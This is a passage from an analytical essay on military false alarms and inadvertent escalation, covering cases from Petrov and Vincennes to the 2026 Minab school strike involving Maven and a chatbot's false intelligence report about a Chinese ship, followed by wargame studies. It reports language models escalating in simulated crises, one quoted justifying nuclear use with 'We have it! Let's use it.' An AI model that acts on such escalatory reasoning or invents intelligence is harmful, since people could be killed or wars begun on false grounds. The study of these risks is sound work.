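This calculation assumes that the radar's and camera's false alarms are independent. If everything that causes a false alarm on the radar also causes one on the camera, the second flag adds no information and the probability stays at 1 per cent. If a tenth of the radar's false alarms have a cause that also affects the camera, about 1,000 harmless contacts get two flags, and the probability drops from 91 per cent to about 9. If the overlap is one in a hundred, the probability is roughly 47 per cent.

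Overlapping evidence can be hard to spot. Ralston assumes independence to keep the arithmetic simple, but warns that a report arriving over a command network may come from an earlier observation by a similar sensor. The system then counts much the same evidence twice. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol suggested that a second radar could even create the error, because two similar radars tracking one aircraft in the same mode could generate a "ghost" missile. This was an outsider's inference, as the title indicates.

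Human observers can also agree and be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that an enemy was approaching. Ramos authorised fire, which wounded two Rangers. The intercepts may have primed the men at the scopes to see an enemy, although the essay doesn't establish that.

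The United States requires two different kinds of source to confirm a nuclear attack, a rule called "dual phenomenology". It relies mainly on infrared satellites and radar, which detect different physical effects. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) cautions that two such sources may still share an error unless analysts fully understand the origins of each one's uncertainty.

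AI can weaken the two-source safeguard when it merges sensor data too early. Richter and Tom describe Chinese research on models that combine readings from several sensors into a single assessment. Merging reduces noise and keeps the system working if one sensor fails, but officers who receive only the combined assessment may be unable to tell whether two sensors agreed or one outweighed the other. Richter and Tom suspect that China lacks a firm two-source rule, though they acknowledge that its system is too secret for them to be highly confident. They also mention the alternative of running a separate model for each type of sensor, which would keep the assessments distinct.

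### Why war differs from the training data

The error rates in these calculations have to come from somewhere. Ralston lists exercises, tests and analyses as sources, and expects the rates to vary with the forces involved, the theatre and the conditions. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes four ways in which conditions can depart from those in which a system learned, and all four occur in war:

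- The inputs change while the task stays the same, as when a battery trained over open sea moves to a mountain border.
- The base rate changes, as when a quiet month ends in a mass raid.
- The meaning of a sign changes. A silent transponder may suggest a fault in peacetime, but in war friendly pilots may switch theirs off to hide.
- An adversary chooses the inputs in order to cause mistakes.

Suppose that unfamiliar terrain raises the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent, so that a flagged contact has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being hostile. A system that still uses the old rate will calculate that chance as 1 per cent and fire, even though the true figure is below its 0.5 per cent threshold. The losses can be exactly what the commanders intended. The fault is unreliability, and a better estimate of p would fix it.

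A system that scores well on familiar data can still fail on unfamiliar data. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested detectors that find landmines in images from drones and ground robots. The ranking of the detectors changed in unfamiliar conditions, so the best performer on familiar images was not a safe choice elsewhere. Larger models were not consistently more robust. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes one reason for such failures. The boundary between two classes can stay in the right place while new cases fall closer to it. A slow cruise missile and a fast light aircraft might both lie near that boundary, where a small measurement error is enough to put either on the wrong side.

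Attackers can create ambiguous contacts on purpose. Weiner and Rocklin, in *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense*, explain that measurement errors make warheads and decoys look more alike, so a defence with crude sensors has to let more warheads through or attack more decoys. An attacker can also try to look friendly. In January 2024 a drone killed American troops at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. According to preliminary reports in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024), the defenders may have mistaken it for a returning American drone. Firing on more doubtful contacts would stop more disguised attackers, but it would also hit more friendly drones. An enemy who understood this could send decoys just to make the defenders more likely to fire.

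There is disagreement about how unfamiliar conditions in the air can get. Ramos opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat but thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter. Hawley's experience suggests more caution, since Patriot's airspace was cluttered enough to produce classification errors. A lack of clutter also does not change the base rate of hostile contacts.

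The Defense Science Board found that Mode IV, the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment in use in Iraq, performed very poorly, and that the problem had already appeared in many training exercises. The panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Later Patriot software was meant to reduce false tracks and improve the newer Mode 5 equipment, according to the 2018 financial year report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office.

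### When waiting can be fatal

Defenders can accept these calculations and still object that they leave out time. Britain's Rapier system took six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile. Systems that protect tanks have to be faster. According to SIPRI, one that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires it from at least 400 metres away. No operator could approve a shot in that time, and a second sensor that needs several seconds would confirm the threat too late.

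The record in Iraq supports part of this objection. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Hawley, a critic of the automatic mode, agrees that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too fast for a person to take part in directly.

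After Patriot units had shot down two friendly aircraft, the US Air Force prohibited them from firing without its specific permission. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. In the mid-1990s, a Defense Science Board task force had concluded that armed forces can reduce friendly fire to a practical minimum but never entirely prevent it.

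The argument for automation is strongest during a heavy raid, when a large share of contacts are hostile and there is little time to decide. It is much weaker in a month with nine missile engagements and 41,000 friendly flights. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were poorly suited to the actual conditions, and it recommended giving operators more control. SIPRI reports that the American Aegis system similarly reserves its fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

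The battery also needs to distinguish between contacts because faster ones leave less time to respond. A ballistic missile travelling at 1,500 metres a second covers 50 kilometres in about half a minute. A cargo plane at 200 metres a second takes more than four minutes, long enough for another radar sweep, a radio call or a look through a camera. The crew can use that time only if the track is correct. In 2003, radar interference gave a Patriot unit a false ballistic missile track. A crew seeing such a track would believe it had only seconds to act.

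## Recorded cases of false threats

Armed forces have acted on false threats many times. The best-documented older cases, from 1983 to 2024, involved satellites, radars and conventional software. Two cases from 2026 involved AI, but the evidence is weaker because the Pentagon has published no findings on either and journalists have relied largely on anonymous officials.

### The Soviet satellite warning of 1983

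Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow signalled a missile launch from the United States, then four more. It used data from a new network of satellites that detected the heat of rocket engines, and it rated the warning as highly reliable. Detection and classification were fully automatic. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, then had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

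Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that he didn't trust the new system, that ground radars showed nothing, and that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The last reason was sound, because a warning of only five launches is much more likely to come from a faulty sensor than from a country starting a nuclear war. He also admitted that he hadn't been sure.

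Nobody was hurt. Soviet investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the system had classified as engine flames.

People disagree about how close this false alarm came to causing a war. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and relations with Washington were very bad. But Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no launch decision could rest on a single source. If Soviet leaders really followed that rule, the lack of radar confirmation might have ended the alarm even if Petrov had reported the attack as real. The story comes mainly from Petrov and a retired commander, Yury Votintsev, who made it public in the 1990s. Moscow has not published a full inquiry.

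### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when its radar detected an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civilian and military traffic. It was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai. The ship's Aegis air defence system could fire by itself, but the crew did not use that mode. Aegis tracked the plane, and the crew had to identify it and decide what to do.

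Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, could compare the crew's reports with the ship's own recordings. They differed on almost everything that mattered:

| | Aegis recordings | Reports from some of the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Above 12,000 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots and increasing |
| Transponder | A civilian code | A code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

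Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The aircraft didn't answer the ship's radio warnings, but most of them went out on a military frequency that an airliner couldn't receive. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight. A sailor checked the timetable but overlooked Flight 655, which had taken off 27 minutes late. Rogers ordered two missiles fired, and all 290 people on board the aircraft died.

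Fogarty called the crew's mistake "scenario fulfilment". After one sailor reported a military code, others fitted later information to the idea that a fighter was attacking. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left the identification equipment pointed at the airport after the airliner flew on. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that later investigations also blamed overwhelmed personnel.

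"Human error" is a fair description, but the design made the error easier. The ship's large screens didn't show altitude, so the crew had to read it from small displays and work out for themselves whether the plane was climbing. Later analysts noticed that the ships' shared network had first labelled the airliner as track 4474, then changed its label to 4131 and given 4474 to an American plane that was descending far away. Anyone who then asked for the altitude of 4474 would have received the American plane's altitude instead of the airliner's.

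### Patriot and three allied aircraft in 2003

Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew sent an identification query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

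The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found several contributing faults. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked the codes for a second kind of query. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats and included little on recognising false alarms.

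The board also criticised the computer's criteria, which were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and fired a missile that damaged it but hurt no one. One false threat had led to another within seconds, though this time everyone involved was on the same side and could sort out the mistake afterwards.

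The second shoot-down, on 2 April, began with a false ballistic missile track. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told crews to keep their launchers on standby so that the system couldn't fire on its own. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer who saw the track ordered the launchers to be made ready as a precaution, and the system, which was still in automatic mode, fired as soon as they were ready, without anyone ordering it to. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

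A person decided to fire on the Tornado, though in a rush. In the F/A-18 case, the officer unknowingly removed that safeguard because "ready" meant something different in the software than it did to the officer. No crew member caught either error in time. The shoot-downs stopped when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission.

### USS Gettysburg and its own jets

Aegis was also involved in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. The newspaper dates the incident to 21 December, while Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened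 Fire* (2025) gives 22 December. The Navy released its heavily redacted investigation a year later.

The strike group had bombed Houthi targets in Yemen and then spent several hours shooting at drones and missiles. Its equipment for telling friend from foe was working poorly. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, kept dropping out. Identification signals were sometimes stale or failed to match the radar tracks, and by one account the identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. Gettysburg had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead was also having problems. Sailors on duty didn't clearly understand which of these functions were working.

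The captain decided to fire. The first missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members had ejected seconds earlier and survived. About a minute later, the second jet's crew watched another missile turn towards them. The pilot kept a hand on the ejection handle and waited, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

A legal officer in the strike group noticed friendly markings on a contact that others were treating as a missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The crew ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. Investigators found that the captain understood the situation poorly and that the team in the ship's combat information centre couldn't help him regain a clear picture of it.

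The Navy concluded that the decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it. The error occurred partly because Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had missed the planning for that day's strikes.

The case is harder to classify than Vincennes because equipment also failed. A Navy officer told reporters that problems in the Aegis software had created risk, and another official said that the identification fault affected other ships. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting the system. Investigators took the faulty equipment into account but still found that all the information available that night did not justify the captain's decision to fire.

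### The Chinese ship and the chatbot

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN reported the incident in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the familiar format apparently made the answer look like ordinary vetted analysis.

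People made all the decisions after that. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Then someone examined the underlying intelligence, and commanders called off the operation before anyone boarded. Nobody was hurt. One source said the report had "almost started a war", which is a judgment about what China might have done.

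It isn't clear who caught the error. Schuler credits unnamed "officials". The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a Special Operations Command analyst, who found that AI had generated the report. That may be a garbled reference to the analyst who used the chatbot, since both articles retell the same CNN story. The difference matters for judging whether the review system worked, though late, by catching the mistake in a routine check, or whether the military was lucky that one person happened to be curious.

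CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, and neither Schuler nor The Jerusalem Post names the ship or the chatbot. Without the analyst's question and the chatbot's answer, outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot invented the nuclear components, misread an ambiguous item on the manifest, or made a guess that the analyst then reported as fact. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, so the account depends on a few anonymous sources. CNN also found that the military has no single standard for checking information produced by AI.

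### The school in Minab

The strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, is by far the most serious of the cases involving AI. Two American cruise missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, called the attack the deadliest reported strike of the conflict up to that point.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American records still classified it as a military site. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article that retells a Bloomberg investigation, reports that satellites could see walls and separate entrances that had apparently cut the school off from the base by 2017. A 2018 satellite image showed bright paint, a football pitch and playground markings.

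An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop its targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and congressional auditors pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

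Seven years after the analyst's note, the old record entered the targeting process. Maven, a system built by Palantir, combines intelligence and helps staff draw up lists of targets. According to Bloomberg's sources, it included the school among its recommended targets for the first day. Such lists had taken hours to prepare in earlier wars and now took minutes. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds.

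Several checks failed or may never have happened. Military doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone did this for the school. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reported that the Pentagon launched a programme in 2022 to reduce civilian casualties and ended it in 2025. As a result, according to Erfan, the civilian-harm team at US Central Command, which ran the war, had shrunk from ten people to one.

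#### How many people died

The counts differ, partly because sources published them at different times:

| Source | Total deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| O'Connor, November 2026 | 156 | 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Information cited in a UN communication, July 2026 | At least 168 | Not given |
| PressTV, July 2026 | 168 | Not given |

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives both UN figures and notes that the higher one was not final. The last row comes from *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026) by PressTV, an Iranian state media outlet. The differences do not change the scale of the disaster.

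#### What part AI played

Headlines have blamed AI more firmly than the evidence supports. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly lists reliance on the AI system Maven as one contributing cause, alongside outdated intelligence and cuts to staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, not the finding of an inquiry.

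Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. This may well be right in a narrow sense, because the record was wrong before Maven used it, and a planner with a paper list could have chosen the same building. Former officials told Newsweek that the AI systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do.

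Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it didn't. If so, people had relaxed a check because they thought the software was doing it, which is a particularly dangerous kind of automation bias. The software also made the pace possible. A planner with a paper list might have made the same mistake, but someone else would have had hours to ask how old the photographs were.

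Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it only copies existing practice. To find out whether AI did so in this campaign, investigators would need the rates of mistaken targets in this campaign and in earlier ones, which nobody has published. Without those rates, they can't tell whether one terrible mistake in a thousand targets is better or worse than the military's earlier record.

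Maven also reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model to suggest targets. No public evidence shows whether Claude had anything to do with the entry for the school.

#### The official findings so far

President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff had known within hours that it was an American strike. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March. In July, lawmakers demanded its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and CNN found that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review. Congressman Jason Crow asked again in October. Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

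The Pentagon had still released nothing by 26 November, after the elections. The UN mission is the only official body to have published conclusions. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of directing an attack against a civilian object. That finding concerns the attackers' conduct and doesn't settle how much Maven contributed.

### What went wrong in each case

The cases differ in what classified the object as a threat, who decided to act on it, and whether the underlying data was correct.

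| Case | What or who identified the threat | Who decided | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet warning, 1983 | Satellites and a computer | Petrov, who rejected the warning | Wrong classification of sunlight |
| Vincennes, 1988 | The crew | The captain | Human misreading of correct data |
| Tornado, 2003 | The Patriot computer | The crew | Wrong classification |
| F/A-18, 2003 | The Patriot system | Nobody, on Scharre's account | False track, and confusion about the firing mode |
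| Gettysburg, 2024 | The crew, with failing equipment | The captain | Human misidentification from poor data |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | A chatbot | Commanders, who stopped in time | Wrong classification of cargo |
| Minab, 2026 | An old record, which Maven used | Commanders, as far as is known | Stale data |

Petrov saved the situation in 1983 by distrusting a false satellite warning, while the Vincennes crew caused the disaster in 1988 by overriding a system that was right. We can therefore infer little about safety from a person's presence until we know what that person can check. Petrov could look for a radar signal that didn't depend on the satellites, and whoever stopped the boarding went back to the intelligence behind the report. The Vincennes crew had correct data in front of them but listened largely to each other.

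Lack of time explains the Patriot and Vincennes cases better than the recent ones. As far as the Patriot crew could tell, the Tornado might have been a missile seconds from impact. A school building doesn't move, and a cargo ship moves slowly enough for an analyst to reread its manifest. In Minab, the hurry came from the plan to hit so many targets on the first day. The building itself posed no risk, so commanders could have taken longer over it.

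These cases are famous, so they can't show how often false threats occur or which kind of error is most common. False alarms that staff dismiss within seconds are common because real attacks are rare, but they rarely make the news.

These cases look like unreliability and human error rather than misaligned objectives. As with the border battery and the cargo plane's livery, the test is whether correct information would have changed the system's choice. The Soviet computer would not have reported missiles if it had recognised the sunlight. A working identification reply would probably have saved the Tornado, and the analyst who used the chatbot presumably wanted to know what was on the ship.

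The rule that flagged the Tornado as a threat is a partial exception. Engineers had made it broad, which made sense if missing a missile was much worse than hitting a friendly aircraft. That may have been reasonable against a better-equipped enemy, but over Kuwait it gave too little weight to returning friendly jets. The designers did care about friendly aircraft, so this was at most a badly weighted objective, and the board of inquiry treated it as a question of setting the right criteria.

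Minab is the strongest candidate, although the evidence implicates the institution at least as much as the software. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses these targeting systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. The number of such targets is a proxy for military success that doesn't account for the chance that a record is out of date or that a target is full of children. By July the head of Central Command was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war continued.

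Even so, a correct record would probably have kept the school off the list, so stale data is the more direct cause. To show misalignment as well, investigators would need to know how Maven ranked its recommendations, and whether a site with seven-year-old photographs scored lower than one with week-old photographs. If age made no difference, they would have to ask whether the designers had overlooked it or the military had never asked them to account for it. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm.

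## From one mistaken attack to a wider conflict

Escalation is an increase in the scale or severity of a conflict, such as a move from threats to violence or from conventional to nuclear weapons. It is inadvertent when the conflict grows through acts that nobody meant to lead to a larger war. Firing the border battery's missile could be such an act. The battery's owners think they stopped an intruder, while the country that lost the cargo plane thinks it was attacked.

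Neither the Patriot shoot-downs nor the destruction of Iran Air 655 started a war. The argument that a future mistake might do so has five steps:

1. An automated system attacks something harmless.
2. The other side takes the attack as deliberate.
3. Its commanders or its own automated systems hit back quickly.
4. Neither side can explain itself or check the facts in time.
5. The replies grow.

Every step in the argument must hold, so the probabilities multiply. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) multiplies probabilities in this way to model how a small war could draw in great powers. The last factor is the probability that nobody calms the crisis down.

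Suppose that after a mistaken attack, each of the other four steps has a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before. Then one mistaken attack in 16, or about 6 per cent, leads to a growing conflict. If AI raised each chance to 70 per cent, the overall risk would almost quadruple, to 24 per cent. A safeguard that halved the chance at any one step would halve the overall risk.

### The evidence for each step

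Many documented mistaken attacks hit the attacker's own side or its allies. When a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, Britain was never going to retaliate against its ally. Friendly-fire cases are therefore evidence that defence systems make mistakes, but counting them all would overestimate how often a mistake gives an adversary a reason to respond.

Governments differ in how readily they accept that an attack was an accident. Iranian leaders rejected the American explanation for Flight 655. When a missile killed two people in a Polish village in November 2022, Polish and NATO leaders first suspected Russia, but they waited, and within about a day they concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. A government that knows its rival's battery can fire by itself may accept that an attack was a malfunction, or may suspect the rival of using the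 machine as an excuse. *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article in Strategic Studies Quarterly, argues that the effect of military AI on stability will depend heavily on what states believe it can do.

A fast automatic response is harder to find in today's systems than the argument suggests. Air defence batteries shoot at things that fly towards them, so two batteries facing each other across a border can't attack each other, however quick they are. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, accordingly treats offensive weapons as a greater concern than air defence, although it mentions the danger to civilian aircraft. In the border example, the other side's commanders respond by loosening their firing rules. Their batteries are then more likely to shoot down the next aircraft that strays, but that could take days or weeks. The response would be much faster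 if the other side had drones that automatically attacked any battery that fired.

Checking and signalling are easier for governments than for machines. Leaders can use a hotline, and there was time to check in Petrov's case and the Chinese ship incident. RAND, an American research institute, judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals between opponents, especially attempts to calm a crisis. The existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air don't help much. Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine commander, told Breaking Defense (2024) that some require precautions an uncrewed vessel can't take, such as posting lookouts, and others cover only craft with crews. A captain who gets no answer from a drone ship can't easily tell whether it is hostile, broken or following its program.

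The Cold War had many tense confrontations but no direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues argue that its proxy wars stayed contained because the superpowers could talk to each other, had hours to decide, recognised each other's nuclear limits, and could keep some distance from what their proxies did. They expect AI to weaken some of these restraints, particularly the time to decide. They also describe the Cold War's management of the risk of escalation as "sometimes barely successful", so the absence of direct war may owe something to luck.

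### Flash wars

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, popularised the idea of a "flash war", in which opposing autonomous weapons react to one another and the fighting escalates before people can understand or stop it. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices.

Rival armies hide their algorithms from each other, as rival trading firms do, so nobody can test in advance how two systems will behave together. Even if each works as its designers planned, the two together may do something neither side wanted. Engineers could test the border battery for years without learning how the neighbour's batteries would react to it.

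War is more dangerous than trading in that no authority can suspend a battle between two countries or undo a missile strike, whereas a stock exchange can halt trading and cancel some of the worst trades afterwards.

War is slower than automated trading in other respects. Trading programs are always interacting and respond to the same prices, whereas armed forces in peacetime rarely fire at all. A program can send another order at almost no cost, but a missile battery runs out of ammunition. Ships and aircraft also take time to arrive.

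Scharre's comparison fits cyber conflict best. Cyberattacks can move at machine speed, so defenders have to let software respond, as the Sasakawa Peace Foundation article points out. Software can also repeat an attack without reloading. Even so, an exchange of cyberattacks becomes a shooting war only if a person or another automated system responds with weapons.

### When replies shrink and when they grow

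A simple calculation separates the effect of speed from the effect of force. Suppose country A's battery mistakenly hits country B with 1 unit of force, and each country then retaliates with k times the force it last received. The first retaliation uses k units of force, the second k², and the tenth k¹⁰.

| k | First answer | Fifth answer | Tenth answer | Total, including the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
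| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 32 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 58 | 171 |

When k is below 1, the exchange fades, and however long it lasts the total stays below

1 / (1 − k)

That limit is 2 units when k is 0.5 and 5 units when k is 0.8. When k is above 1, there is no limit until someone stops or runs out of weapons.

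One restrained side can end the fight if its restraint outweighs the other's aggression. Suppose side A answers each attack with a times the force it received, and side B with b times. Each full round then multiplies the force by a × b. If a is 1.5 and b is 0.6, the product is 0.9, so the exchange fades even though A always hits back harder. Lewis Fry Richardson, who modelled arms races in the first half of the twentieth century, found a similar condition for whether a race stabilises or grows without limit.

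Neither side has to want escalation for k to exceed 1. If both sides intend to match the damage they suffered but overestimate it by 20 per cent, each response is 1.2 times as large as the attack before it (k = 1.2), and the tenth response is about six times as large as the original mistaken attack.

Now suppose that leaders need an hour to step in. If k is 1.2 and an answer comes every 20 minutes, there are three answers in that hour, and the last is 1.7 units. If an answer comes every two minutes, there are 30, and the last is 237 units. But if k is 0.8, the thirtieth answer is about a thousandth of a unit, and the faster exchange fades sooner. Speed makes an exchange worse only when each answer is larger than the one before, so a flash war requires automated replies that are disproportionate as well as quick.

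In reality, k changes with what each side has lost. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the 150 deaths it might cause would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have responded very differently if a crew had been killed.

### RAND's wargame with thinking machines

A wargame that RAND published in 2020 explored this difference between losing machines and losing people. It was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous weapons. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the lead author, Yuna Wong, said the main question was whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

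In the game described in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation article, the United States began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. The Americans and Japanese then set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy during a joint exercise near disputed islands, and China only watched.

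China followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed. China moved on to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China replied with a large missile attack on their fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. China declared victory. The Americans said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

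RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Judging by this account of the moves, misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much. The Americans had plenty of time to consider the one-ship blockade and still couldn't interpret it, and the first deaths came from a decision by the United States and Japan, the side that relied more on human judgment.

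The game is consistent with a k that rises when people die. The players tolerated several losses of machines, but Wong said that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature". RAND considered it riskiest to have machines make the decisions while people are exposed to the weapons, as was largely the case for China. It considered the reverse arrangement safest, but this left the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves.

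One game can't show how likely these events are. The machines didn't exist yet, so people had to imagine how they would behave. Different players might also have left the submarine alone.

### Language models as national leaders

Language models made it possible to run such games many times with machines making the choices. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model play eight fictional countries for 14 turns. They tested five models, now long obsolete, and ran each one ten times in each of three scenarios. The countries chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action, from −2 for de-escalation through 28 for non-nuclear violence to 60 for nuclear use.

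These are the results for the neutral scenario, in which no attack had taken place before the game began:

| Model | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant move towards peace in any scenario. Escalation scores sometimes jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that would let them predict these jumps. Countries also built up their armed forces, even though they could have disarmed and benefited from doing so.

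GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 with that training never used nuclear weapons in any of the game's three scenarios. This suggests that training can remove much of the worst behaviour, although the base model was also less able to follow the game's instructions.

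Rivera and colleagues had no human players, but they noted that people in similar games tend to be more cautious. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), a study led by Max Lamparth of Stanford, directly compared 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with language models simulating the players' responses. The researchers found that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and that changes to the scenario affected them significantly. The crisis had no nuclear options, so the study can't show whether experts and models differ about nuclear weapons.

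### Payne's nuclear crises

Newer models have played longer and more dangerous games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

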